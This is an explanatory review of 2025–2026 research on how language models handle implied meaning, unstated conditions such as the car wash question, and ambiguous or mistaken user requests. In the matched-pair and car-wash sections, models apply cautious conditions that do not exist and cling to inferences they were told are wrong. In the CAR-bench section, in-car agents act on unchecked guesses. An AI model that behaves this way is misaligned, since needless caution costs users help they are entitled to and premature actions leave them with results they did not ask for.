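The readings differ in the bottom two rows, which cover the cases where nobody has mown the lawn and where nobody is hungry. Both rows are logically possible, so there may or may not be any money or pizza. But people usually take the lawn sentence to allow only the last row, where there is no money, and the pizza sentence to allow only the row above it, where there is pizza.

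In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) tested 313 people and 25 models on such sentences in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. They ran the models in October and November 2025. In one prompt, Mary has said that Paul would get 50 euros if he mowed the lawn, but the lawn has not been mown. The question was "Based on what Mary says, is it true that Paul got 50€?", and the expected answer was no. In another, John is not hungry, and Mary says that if he is hungry there is pizza in the oven. The question was whether there is pizza, and the expected answer was yes. In the control questions, p was true, so the usual readings and logic gave the same answer.

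People gave the lawn sentences their strengthened reading in more than 88% of cases and took the pizza sentences as unconditional in 57%. On the control questions, models as a group did as well as people. On the critical ones they did much worse, and most of them followed one of two patterns:

- Twelve models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, stuck to the truth table for both kinds of sentence. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected answer to 11.1% of the critical lawn questions and 2.8% of the pizza ones.
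- Eight models, including Llama 3.3 and Kimi K2, treated every "if" as "if and only if". Llama 3.3 got 97.2% of the critical lawn questions right and 16.7% of the pizza ones.

The other five fitted neither pattern, and one of them tended to answer yes to everything. Accuracy didn't depend on the language, whether a model was open or closed, which of two common designs it had, or whether its developers had trained it to reason.

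### Is it a bias towards the literal?

Morosi and colleagues attribute the results to what they call a "Decontextualization Bias". They argue that models rely on the form and literal content of a sentence and don't fully take in the context people use to interpret it. When a literal reading competes with a richer one, models default to the literal one. They think this happens because models don't learn language in real situations. They argue that making models bigger won't be enough by itself to overcome the bias, but they don't claim that models can never overcome it.

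The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, partly because the truth-table answer is defensible. Mary never said what would happen if Paul left the lawn alone, and as Morosi and colleagues point out, he could logically still earn the money some other way, such as by cooking dinner. The prompt asks what is true "based on what Mary says", so someone reading it literally might well reply that her words don't settle the matter.

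The scoring handled that reply poorly. The researchers sorted people's answers into true, false and undetermined, but models' answers only into true and false. Since the expected answer was always yes or no, a person who answered "it can't be determined" lost the point. The researchers would have had to class the same answer from a model as true or false, although it was neither. Noncommittal answers matter a great deal here because a strict reading of Mary's words should produce exactly those answers.

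The human results are also less clear-cut than the expected answers suggest. With the pizza sentences, 43% of people's answers didn't match the "correct" one. This is consistent with an earlier study of English speakers, which found the unconditional reading in about 58% of cases. A model that gives the same answer as a large minority of people is hardly failing to reason like a human, but there still needs to be an explanation for why a whole group of models almost never gives the majority answer.

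The bigger difficulty is that a preference for literal meaning describes only the models that followed the truth table. The eight that read every "if" as "if and only if" added a meaning that the words don't have, even where most people wouldn't. Both groups may well be ignoring context.

The finding that people changed their reading from sentence to sentence, while most models didn't, does hold up. This matters in ordinary use. For example, someone who tells an assistant "If you need the figures, they're in the blue folder" means that the figures are there whether or not the assistant needs them.

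### Pia and Lisa

Models look quite different when the task forces them to commit to an interpretation. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 follow written instructions for stacking coloured blocks on a grid. Some instructions left out the colour or the number of blocks. If the speaker asks for three blue blocks and then for "two blocks" next to them, the natural guess is that these should be blue too.

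The instructions came from two speakers. Pragmatic Pia left something out only when the builder could recover it from the previous step. Literal Lisa also left things out, but the builder could rely only on what she said. Each speaker gave 20 instructions, of which 12 were incomplete. For Lisa's incomplete instructions, the natural guess was right 4 times and wrong 8 times. After every attempt, the model saw the structure the speaker wanted, so it could learn which speaker to trust.

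With Pia, GPT made the cooperative inference in 98% of cases, Claude in 92.4% and Gemini in 88.8%, all without any examples to learn from. If the models had a strong bias towards literal meaning, Pia would have been the difficult partner for them. These models came out within months of GPT-5 and the other models that followed the truth table in the conditionals study, and two of them belong to the same families. The third, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was tested in both studies. It almost never inferred more than logic allows on the lawn questions, but it regularly filled in colours and heights that Pia hadn't mentioned.

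The difference may arise because a model can say that Mary's words don't settle the question of payment, but has to choose a colour when it builds a tower. If so, models can draw pragmatic inferences more readily than they do when asked whether a statement is true.

The models had trouble with Lisa. Claude kept making the same inference with her 92.4% of the time, despite being told repeatedly that it was wrong. GPT dropped to 79% and Gemini to 70%. The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after each structure. On incomplete instructions, the average rating was lower with Lisa than with Pia by 0.6 points for GPT, 0.28 for Gemini and only 0.1 for Claude. All three stayed confident about Lisa's complete instructions, which was right because those were reliable.

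With Lisa, the models inferred more than her words said, even though they had evidence that she couldn't be trusted to mean it. This is the opposite of reading too literally, which misses what a speaker means beyond the words. In Grice's terms, the models drew the implicature but were slow to cancel it.

In a second experiment, the models could ask one question per instruction. They earned 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one and lost 5 for asking a question. If p is the chance that the natural guess is right, guessing earns 20p − 10 points on average, while asking and then building correctly earns 5. Asking is therefore better whenever p is below 75%. Pia's omissions were always recoverable, so the best policy with her is never to ask. With Lisa, p is about 33%, so a builder who has learned this should ask about every incomplete instruction.

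None of the models did this. GPT hardly asked anything and got 73.1% of the structures right. On average, Gemini asked Pia about 11.75 of her 12 incomplete instructions, and lost nearly 59 of a possible 200 points by doing so. It asked Lisa about all 12 of hers. Claude asked Pia 8.5 questions and Lisa 9.5. GPT's behavior is the most striking because its confidence ratings had shown that it could tell the two speakers apart.

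People adjusted to the speaker, though not by much. The 40 participants who asked any questions did so on 37.1% of trials with Lisa and 27.5% with Pia. Their task differed from the models' because nobody answered their questions and asking took only the effort of typing. The comparison shows that people were sensitive to the speaker, but it doesn't show that they would have scored more points.

### Replies without words

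People often answer without saying anything. Someone who asks "Am I disturbing you?" and gets only silence can usually tell that the answer is yes. Eo and Lim tested language models on written versions of such replies, with three dots for silence, emoji for facial expressions and short descriptions for gestures. In one example, a character demands ten pages of a report every day, and the other points to a broken laptop. The models had to choose the best of five interpretations.

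People got 91% of these nonverbal replies right. The best model, Qwen with 72 billion parameters, got 76%, and o3 got 73%. GPT-4o got only 46%, although it had scored 82% when the indirect replies were in words. The models' average accuracy was 67% for gestures, 51% for facial expressions and 45% for silence. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family.

In the three models whose mistakes Eo and Lim examined, more than half of the errors were vague descriptions such as "A is asking a question, and B is not responding to it." Only 11 to 23% were outright misreadings. The vague descriptions are true, but the instructions asked for the underlying intention, so they are harder to defend than the models' answers in the conditionals study. Here the models do seem to have stopped at a surface description of the conversation.

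Eo and Lim's prompt also included an instruction to assume that both people were taking part in good faith, which is close to stating Grice's cooperative principle. When they removed that line, all four models they retested did worse. Examples of correctly interpreted replies helped some of the larger models, especially o3, which suggests that o3 could make many of these inferences once it was given examples of the expected kind of answer. None of the models was a leading one by the time the study appeared in June 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

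### When speakers know different things

Grice's driver and passer-by can both see the stranded car, but conversation gets harder when each person knows something the other doesn't. In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) gave models a building game in which three Directors each see one side of a Lego structure. The Directors have to describe what they see to a Builder, who chooses which instruction to follow and is the only one who can move the blocks.

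Playing as a lone Builder that could see all three views, GPT-4.1-mini finished about 92% of the structure, adding 62.4 percentage points to what was already on the board. When the same model also played the Directors, the team added only 10.1 points in 20 turns, even though every player could still see all three views. With private views, the team added 5.8 points. The difference between the two team results may be due to chance, because their standard errors are 4.6 and 1.6 points. The gap between the lone Builder and the team is far too large to be due to chance, but communication isn't the only cause, since the lone Builder also had a program that suggested three legal moves at every step.

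When the Builder could try out moves before making one, telling it to think about what the Directors meant raised the gain from 5.8 to 8.7 points. Without that tool, the team made no progress with the same advice. The advice made no clear difference when the newer GPT-5.4-mini played the Directors. VanderHoeven and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4-mini's instructions were already clear enough for a Builder that took them literally. If they are right, misunderstandings between models can result as much from how the speaker words its instructions as from how the listener interprets them.

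They also turned Grice's maxims into conditions on an instruction. Write φ(u) for the facts that an instruction states, φ(d) for the facts in the Director's private view and φ(w) for the facts already true on the board. A useful instruction has to be true of the Director's view and add something new:

φ(u) ⊆ φ(d) and φ(u) ⊄ φ(w)

How well it conveys what is missing depends on this ratio:

|φ(u) ∩ φ(d)| / |φ(u) ∪ (φ(d) ∖ φ(w))|

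If a Director can see four facts that are missing from the board and correctly states one of them, the ratio is 1/4. It reaches 1 only if the Director states all four and adds nothing false. Few people would meet this standard in a single turn either.

The conditions predict that false or irrelevant instructions will lead to moves that fail, while incomplete or confusing ones will lead to legal moves in the wrong place. The results broadly agreed. False descriptions of colour, size or position hurt performance most, followed by irrelevant instructions, such as a Director asking for changes to a finished wall, and then by overlong instructions. Giving two instructions at once hardly mattered, because even the older Builder could handle them. The newer Builder coped better with overlong instructions but could not recover from irrelevant ones.

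## Conditions nobody states: the car wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin posted this question: "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away ..." The question leaves out the obvious condition that the car has to be at the car wash. He tried it on ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral, and all four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

The car has to be at the car wash to be washed. This is an unstated condition, a requirement that the goal depends on but nobody mentions. The question spread quickly because it seemed so easy.

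### 53 models and 10,000 people

The best-known test of the question comes from Opper, a company that sells access to language models. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* made each model choose between "walk" and "drive" and give its reasoning. On the first try, 11 of the 53 correctly said drive. Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, were right every time. Another 15 were right some of the time, and 33 were never right.

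Most of the wrong answers recommended walking because 50 m is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Some of the right answers were just as poorly reasoned. The first answer from Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than a 50 m drive. Its answers in the ten repeats gave the same argument but concluded each time that the user should walk. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer mentioned that the car might have to go through the wash, but still recommended walking.

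Opper also had another company put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said drive. So the answer is less obvious than people who shared the question assumed. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, which Wunderlich says made it about as reliable as the average person. But that figure measures how often one model gave the right answer, while the human figure measures how many people did. Those who said walk may have been answering in a hurry.

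Opper ran this test, and its post recommends the kind of product it sells. Ten runs are also too few to prove that a model is reliable. A model that is right 80% of the time would still answer correctly all ten times in about one test in nine.

### The frame problem

Commenters soon connected the question with the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Jo (2026) explains the problem in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*: a system has to work out which facts stay the same when somebody acts, but it has no principled way of knowing which unstated facts matter.

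If a man walks to the car wash, his location changes and almost nothing else does. His kitchen is still the same colour, and his car is still in the driveway. A person thinks of the car and ignores the kitchen, usually without noticing the choice. Early AI researchers had to write such facts down as rules, and the list of things an action leaves unchanged has no obvious end. Language models don't need the list because they have learned a great deal about cars and kitchens from text, but they still have to recall the relevant fact when it is needed.

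### How distance changes the answer

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, investigated whether the unstated condition settles a model's answer or just influences it. They used seven models whose parameters anyone can download, so they could read off the probability of each answer directly. Their score was

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score indicates a preference for walking, and a negative one a preference for driving. The researchers tried 14 distances between 10 m and 100 km, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close.

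Walking to the car wash is wrong at any distance. If the need to bring the car determined the models' answers, Li and colleagues reasoned, the car wash scores should form a flat line below zero. Instead, the scores fell with distance much as the coffee scores did, but from a lower starting point. The same happened when the researchers replaced the car wash with a petrol station or a tyre shop. Six of the seven models preferred walking in all six wordings of the car wash question at 100 m, and they switched to driving only at distances between 200 m and 3 km.

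The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. For coffee 10 m away, its score was +0.9, so walking was about two and a half times as probable as driving. The car wash lowered its scores by about 2.5 on average:

0.9 − 2.5 = −1.6

That is below zero, so the answer is "drive". The measured score at 10 m was −2.1, because the shift varies somewhat with distance.

Qwen3-32B started at +8.4 for coffee. Its average shift was slightly larger, at 2.9, but that still leaves +5.5, and the measured score was +4.9. So the condition had slightly more influence on the model that got the answer wrong. GPT-OSS-120B got it right mainly because it started with only a weak preference for walking.

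A model can answer correctly at every distance without its score staying flat. Someone who would always drive to a car wash might still feel surer at 10 km than at 50 m, and GPT-OSS-120B's car wash score stayed below zero at every distance. The scores also reflect what a model would answer before writing any reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B did much worse in tests that let it write more, and in Opper's test it was right once in ten runs. The sweeps are therefore a poor guide to what a user would see, although they do show that the condition and the distance both affect the answer.

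### Five kinds of unstated condition

To find out how common the problem is, Li and colleagues wrote a test of 500 prompts and gave it to 14 models. In 142 of the prompts, an obvious but wrong choice competes with an unstated condition of one of five kinds:

- Presence: an object has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash.
- Capability: the method can't do the job, like carrying a sofa home on foot.
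- Validity: something the plan relies on isn't so, like driving on a flat tyre.
- Scope: the place doesn't offer the service, like a petrol station that doesn't repair tyres.
- Procedure: a step or a time limit gets in the way, like a shop that has closed.

The models got 84.2% of these prompts right on average, but only 61.5% of those that required an object to be present. They averaged between 81.7% and 93.3% on the other four kinds, so the car wash question is an unusually hard example of its type. Scores on the object prompts ranged from 29.4% for Llama 4 Scout to 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

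Accuracy rose as the misleading detail became weaker. Nineteen of the scenarios came in three versions that varied the strength of this detail. In one scenario, the car wash was "literally 50 meters from my front door", about ten minutes' walk away or about two miles away. Models got 70.0% of the strongest versions right, 76.1% of the middle ones and 84.3% of the weakest.

### The couch and the lamp

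A model can answer the car wash question correctly without taking into account that the car has to be there, if it has learned that "drive" is the safer answer to questions like this. One way to check is to ask whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. The model's answer should change to "walk", unless it always gives the safer answer.

Li and colleagues built 100 matched pairs of scenarios on this principle. The two versions in each pair differ by a few words at most. In one pair, "couch" becomes "lamp", which removes the condition because a person can carry a lamp. At least four out of five human raters had to agree on the best action in each version, and that action had to differ between the two. Ten models then each answered every question seven times.

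The researchers measured selectivity, which is how far a model's choice changes when the condition goes away:

S = pA − pR

Here pA is the probability that the model chooses the action the condition calls for when the condition applies, and pR is the probability that it chooses the same action when the condition is absent. A perfect model scores 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always chooses that action scores 1 − 1 = 0, even though it is right whenever the condition applies.

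For GPT-5.4, S is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. The table compares GPT-5.4 with some of the other models, using selectivity scores that Li and colleagues calculated from unrounded figures.

| | pA (condition applies) | pR (condition absent) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
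| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above the human raters, and its lead was far too small to show that it is better than people (its 95% confidence interval is 0.82 to 0.92). The human score is also inflated, because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose which scenarios to keep.

Most tests of unstated conditions report only pA, a model's accuracy on questions where the condition applies. Averaging this with its accuracy on the versions where the condition doesn't apply gives a fairer figure. GPT-5.4 got 92% of the questions right when the condition applied and 69% when it didn't, which averages to 80.5%, so pA alone made it look more than 11 points better. pA was higher than the average for all ten models, because each applied absent conditions more often than it missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition, but it came only fourth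 in selectivity because it applied absent ones 18% of the time.

So the typical mistake in these pairs is the opposite of the one that made the car wash question famous. For example, a user who asks about moving a lamp may well get advice suited to moving a couch.

Presence conditions, which require an object to be at the destination, are a partial exception. The models chose the right action only 73% of the time, compared with 92% to nearly 100% for the other kinds of condition. GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time. In a question about whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving less than half the time on average. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all the presence questions right. There were only 16 presence scenarios, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

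### Do better prompts help?

Jo, an independent researcher, tried to fix the car wash answer by changing the instructions that came before the question. Without instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got it wrong in all 20 runs. Telling it to act as an expert adviser made no difference. When Jo added facts about the user, including that the user's car was parked in the driveway, it was right 30% of the time. When Jo instead told it to write down the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order, it was right 85% of the time.

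Jo attributes the successes to the step in which the model states the task. In all 17 successful runs, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash. In the three failures, it wrote about getting the person there. The instruction to state the task added no facts about the car, so the model must have been able to supply the missing one itself.

The improvement was fragile. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, gave the same short instructions to the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right in all 100 runs. Jo then tested the instructions inside a job-interview coaching product's prompt, which is more than 60 lines long. The model was right in none of 20 runs with one user profile and in 30% of runs with another.

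Jo blames lines such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. One reply from a separate trial began "Short answer: Walk." and then explained that the car had to be at the car wash. Jo's explanation is plausible, but the long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and to keep its answers short, and Jo didn't test these changes one at a time. Jo also didn't run Sonnet 4.6 without the instructions, so it is unclear how much they contributed to its perfect score.

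A bigger problem is that both studies used only the trick question. A prompt that made the model answer "drive" to everything would have scored 100%. Li and colleagues therefore tried three common kinds of prompt on their matched pairs, telling the model to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model gave a statistically reliable improvement, with breaking the goal into steps raising DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04. Listing conditions seemed to lower GPT-5.4's selectivity by about the same amount, although the same prompt had raised its score on the 500-prompt test by nine points. The two tests differ in format and marking as well as in pairing, so pairing may not fully explain the different results.

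A fourth prompt told the model to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable. DeepSeek R1 then applied conditions that were absent 31 percentage points more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. A test using only the trick questions would have shown almost no change.

More reasoning might be a better remedy. In IBM's article *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, company scientist Chris Hay says the models that fail are typically small or have "thinking" switched off. Opper's results only partly support this. Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it, but Perplexity's reasoning model, Sonar Reasoning Pro, was never right.

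*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) reports that thinking modes made four models apply unstated conditions much more often. But a single language model marked the replies, and this kind of marking can be very inaccurate. When Li, Zhang and colleagues told a marking model which condition a scenario was about, it rejected 95 of 96 correct answers to the versions without that condition. It marked all 96 correctly when they left the condition out of its instructions.

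### Why do models say "walk"?

Perhaps models say "walk" because the distance is the most prominent detail in the question, and a short distance is usually a good reason to walk. The distance sweeps and the rise in accuracy when the car wash is further away both support this. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, found a similar pattern with 1,145 impossible tasks, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, set in prompts containing many numbers. Models failed more often when a prompt contained more numbers. The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised the problem and declined the task 54.8% of the time.

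As in the coffee mug exam, Wu and colleagues kept only prompts that had made a model fail. Their test also includes only impossible tasks. They found that models did much better when told to check first whether a task was feasible, but a model that objected to every task would also do well on this test.

Li, Krishnan and Padman used probes like those in the Othello experiments to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether a prompt contained the condition. They tested two open models, and the probes were 94.5% accurate for Qwen3-14B and 88% accurate for GPT-OSS-20B. But the strength of this signal was only weakly related to which answer the model preferred. They then copied in internal activity from a version of the prompt that stated the condition. This strongly shifted Qwen3-14B towards the right answer but had no effect on GPT-OSS-20B.

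They conclude that the models represent the condition but fail to use it. That may be too strong, because prompts with and without the condition also differ in their wording. A probe could partly be detecting words like "gift card".

Others blame the question. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, suggests that a model can hardly know what someone wants if the question is deliberately murky. People who want their car washed don't normally wonder whether to walk to the car wash. A listener who expects questions to make sense might look for another reading, for instance that the car is already there. This could explain why some people answered "walk."

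It fits the models less well, since the reasons in their answers were usually about fuel and exercise, not where the car was. The matched pairs are also stronger evidence than the original question, because the raters agreed on the answers and models still missed many of the presence conditions. However, the raters scored the scenarios only about 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5 for naturalness, so odd wording may explain part of the gap.

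A third possibility is that the model never represents the situation as a car in one place and a car wash in another. In Opper's test, Claude Opus 4.5 advised the user to walk to the car wash and then drive the car through it. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) presents an alternative, a program that reasons from explicit facts and rules. One rule is that a car and a car wash must be in the same place for the car to be washed. The car is with its owner, not at the car wash, so any workable plan has to move the car. The program gets the right answer easily, but only after a person has chosen the relevant facts and written them down, which is the difficult part of the frame problem.

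Models can often work out the unstated condition themselves when prompted. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking, Jo asked it, "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?" In the runs without the structured instructions, it corrected itself at least 95% of the time. Jo admits that the question is leading, but it doesn't give the car's location. So the model was able to work out the situation but hadn't done so in its first answer.

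The evidence best supports the idea that a prominent detail often determines a model's answer before the model has considered what the goal requires. It counts against the stronger claim that models can't picture the situation. But a bias towards prominent details can't explain why models apply conditions that aren't there. With the lamp, the tempting choice is also the right one, and models still sometimes avoid it. They may have learned to prefer the cautious option in general. Memorising "drive" as the answer to the viral question is unlikely to be the main cause, because models applied nonexistent conditions about as often with the other kinds of condition as with presence.

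### Models released since the summer

None of these studies tested the car wash question on a model released since the summer of 2026. Danilevsky says that models no longer fail on the original wording because they have learned it from the internet.

The closest recent evidence comes from tests in which models have to work out what a task requires. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) gave 25 models sets of fictional documents, such as receipts and witness statements, that together contain a logic puzzle. In one condition the puzzle wasn't stated, so the model had to find it, solve it and take the action that the documents called for. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 80% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 only 22%, although Claude was second-best at recovering the facts. Most models did better when they were told the question, but GPT-6 Sol did worse.

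These puzzles are much more complicated than the car wash question, and nobody has measured how well people do on them. The prompt also makes it clear that there is something to work out, unlike a question someone asks about a car wash.

*FDE-Gym* (2026) is closer to ordinary work, with models building systems for a client and able to ask questions along the way. Three leading models scored between 0.73 and 0.82 when given all the requirements at the start. When they had to discover the requirements themselves, they scored between 0.39 and 0.62 on the same 20 tasks, an average drop of 0.28 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.39). Part of the drop came from asking more questions, but the systems they delivered were also worse. The older GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.51 to 0.15.

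## What the user wants: obeying, guessing or asking

People who write to a chatbot, like clients, rarely give a complete list of requirements. Suppose Rosa has arranged lunch with Sam on Thursday. She tells an assistant that can send email, "Tell Sam I can't make Thursday." Her stated request is a message to Sam. Her underlying goal, which is what she wants the message to achieve, could be to find another day or to get out of the lunch for good. The request is underspecified, meaning it leaves out something the assistant needs to know to carry it out well, in this case whether to suggest another date.

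The assistant can respond in three ways, and each has a cost if it turns out to be wrong:

- It can do what she said and tell Sam only that she can't come. If Rosa hoped to meet another day, Sam may think she has lost interest, and she will have to write to him again.
- It can act on a guess and propose the following Thursday. If Rosa was looking for a way out, she now has a second lunch to get out of.
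- It can ask her whether to suggest another day. If the answer was obvious, it has wasted her time. If she has put her phone away, Sam may be sitting in the restaurant before she replies.

Requests can be unclear in other ways too. The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* describes a test, mostly in Chinese, that gives agents four kinds of ambiguous search. The description may fit several people or things, or it may fit several periods or versions. The user may ask for "the best" of something without saying how to rank it, or the query may contain a factual error, so that nothing fits.

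### When a question is worth asking

Asking pays when a wrong guess would cost more, on average, than the question. If q is the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong, L the cost of a wrong guess and c the cost of asking, it should ask when

q × L > c

Suppose Rosa would need ten minutes to undo an unwanted invitation and one minute to answer a question. If the assistant is 80% sure that she wants another date, guessing would take 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes of her time on average, so it should ask. If it is 95% sure, guessing would take 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 minutes, so it should go ahead. Over a hundred messages like the second, guessing would take about 50 minutes of her time, while asking would take 100.

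How much harm a mistake does depends a lot on what the assistant is allowed to do. If it only drafts the email and Rosa presses "send", she can fix a wrong guess in a few seconds by deleting a line, so the assistant should hardly ever ask. If it is emailing 300 customers itself, it should ask even when it is nearly certain.

The arithmetic is easy, but the assistant has to estimate q, and models can be bad at this. In the block-building experiment, Claude stayed almost as confident with Literal Lisa as with Pragmatic Pia, even though it kept getting Lisa's instructions wrong. The rule also assumes that only the user can supply the answer. If Rosa's calendar has the entry "lunch with Sam, moved to the 14th", the assistant can find that out without asking her.

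### What goes wrong in real conversations

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, measured how often unclear requests cause trouble in practice, using a random sample of 249,834 conversations that people had with Claude on its website between April 25 and May 9, 2026. The Stanford researchers wrote questions about the conversations, Anthropic had a language model answer them for each conversation, and the researchers received totals for groups of similar conversations. To protect users' privacy, they did not read the conversations themselves. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*, they were free to publish findings the company might not like.

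Friction, meaning anything that slowed a user's progress, appeared in 49.7% of conversations. In 42.0% of those (about 21% of all conversations), the user left something out and the model then misread the request. In another 18.8% of the conversations with friction, a vague request was the only cause. Vague requests therefore contributed to friction in roughly 30% of all conversations with Claude in those two weeks. The model was the only source in 38.6% of the conversations with friction, usually because it couldn't do what the user wanted or because it made something up.

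These figures are rough. The definition of friction includes back-and-forth to clarify a request, so a conversation in which Claude asked a sensible question could count as friction. The researchers also did little to check the labels. They compared the model's labels with their own on ten conversations for each question, and the two agreed only 56% of the time at first. They then rewrote the instructions until the model's labels matched theirs on all ten. Because they used those conversations to revise the instructions, the final match doesn't show how accurate the labels were on the rest. A model reading a transcript also probably misses many people who never noticed their answer was bad.

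The finding that people start out vague is easier to believe. Users' requests most often got the second-lowest score on the researchers' scale for precise wording. The average score was only 21% higher for high-stakes tasks than for trivial ones, while the length of the conversation nearly doubled, from 6.5 turns to 12.4. People seem to sort out many of the details as they go along, which creates difficulties when a model has to put together a request spread over several turns.

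When something went wrong, telling the model what was wrong worked better than rewording the request. Conversations had a productive outcome 81.5% of the time when users challenged the model's reasoning and 76.8% of the time when they corrected a factual error. When users just reworded the request, 19.8% of conversations ended unproductively. This wasn't an experiment, so users who could point to the error may simply have had easier problems than those who only felt that the answer was off. Shao and colleagues also counted an outcome as productive if it led to clarification, refinement or learning, all of which can happen without the user getting what they came for.

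### Clear questions with a mistake inside

Rosa's request was incomplete, but a complete request can also rest on a mistake. Information Matters' *Right Answers to Wrong Questions* (2025) draws on interviews with people who work at airport information desks. In one example, a passenger asks where to find the tax refund station, but at the wrong stage of her journey. Her question is clear, so a clerk who listens only for ambiguity will give her correct directions to a station she can't use yet.

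A common version of this is the XY problem, in which somebody wants to achieve X, assumes that Y is the way to do it, and asks only about Y. *XYBench*, released by the research institute Ai2 in November 2026, tests models on 8,115 such questions. In one example, a person asks how to thicken frosting that keeps sliding off the cupcakes, but it is sliding because the cupcakes are still too warm.

The questions came from four places:

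| Source | Questions |
|---|---|
| Guides on WikiHow, a site of household and practical advice | 6,272 |
| Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers | 1,557 |
| Stack Exchange, a group of forums on many subjects | 184 |
| Examples that the researchers chose by hand | 102 |

People wrote the forum questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the WikiHow questions based on mistakes that a reader of the guides could plausibly make. The researchers then made sure that each question gave enough context for an expert to work out the underlying goal.

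Five models answered each question once and could not ask anything back. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether each answer contained a fix for the stated request, whether it contained one for the underlying goal, and which of the two got most of the attention. It also judged whether the answer steered the person towards the goal and away from the mistaken approach.

On the Stack Overflow questions, GPT-5 mentioned a fix for the underlying goal in 71% of its answers, compared with 67% of the top human answers. The other four models did so in 59% to 66%. But GPT-5 often spent most of its answer on the question as asked. It made the underlying goal the main subject of only 41% of its answers, compared with 55% of the top human answers, and no other model did better.

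This matters if the person in the kitchen stops reading after the first paragraph or tries the suggestions in order, but less if she reads to the end. An answer that covers both possibilities may be better when it isn't certain that she has made a mistake. A long answer that covers more points will also naturally spend less of its length on each one.

The comparison also favors people, because the researchers decided what the person asking wanted from the accepted answer and the three highest-scored human answers, then measured human answers against that standard. This makes GPT-5's small lead in mentioning the right fix more impressive and the human lead in focus less so. The judge was also least reliable on focus. Two human reviewers agreed with it between 74% and 80% of the time, compared with at least 97.5% on whether a fix appeared at all.

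Ai2 removed questions for which a literal answer would have been enough. This is reasonable in a collection of XY problems, but it means a model that treated every question as a mistake could score very well, even though some people want thicker frosting simply because they like it thick. XYBench has no matched pairs like the couch and the lamp, which showed in the research on the car wash question that models often respond to problems that aren't there.

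Earlier work also suggests that models can detect more problems than they point out. *Hidden in Plain Sight* tested nine models that can read images, including o3 and GPT-4o, on requests with a flaw that the model had to infer from the context. The models often went along with the request even though they could spot the flaw when prompted directly. The paper's proposed explanation is that the models put compliance with the user first. However, a direct prompt also reveals that there is something to look for, and realizing that may be the hardest part.

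Letting a mistake pass can do harm in medicine. For *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues had three cancer doctors assess models' answers to questions from real patients. The answers were generally accurate but often failed to address false assumptions in the questions. For instance, a patient who wrongly believes that no treatment is left might ask only how to cope, and could get kind and accurate advice about coping without being told that treatment is still available.

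### Acting too soon

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tested models as in-car assistants with 58 tools for actions such as setting the route, opening windows and sending email. Another model played the driver. In 50 of the tasks, the request was deliberately ambiguous.

For example, the driver asks to change the destination to Paris, and there are several routes. The model should check the car's stored preferences and, if they show that this driver always wants the fastest route, choose that one. If they don't show which route the driver wants, it should ask. The model failed if it acted on a wrong guess or asked about something it could have looked up.

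Each model tried every task three times. GPT-5 solved 18 of the 50 ambiguous tasks every time, another 16 once or twice, and the remaining 16 never. GPT-5.2 was the most dependable of the eleven models, solving 21 every time, but a lead of three tasks over GPT-5 is too small to mean much. The ambiguous tasks were clearly harder than the ordinary ones, which GPT-5 solved every time in 66% of cases, compared with 36% for the ambiguous ones. Ambiguity wasn't the only difficulty, though, since GPT-5 still failed at least once on a third of the ordinary tasks.

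The researchers reviewed failures by hand and attributed about 90% of GPT-5's failures on the ambiguous tasks to "premature actions", in which it either acted on its best guess or asked the driver before looking at the information in the car. Models that reasoned first made fewer logical errors and broke fewer serious rules, but reasoning did little to stop them from acting too early.

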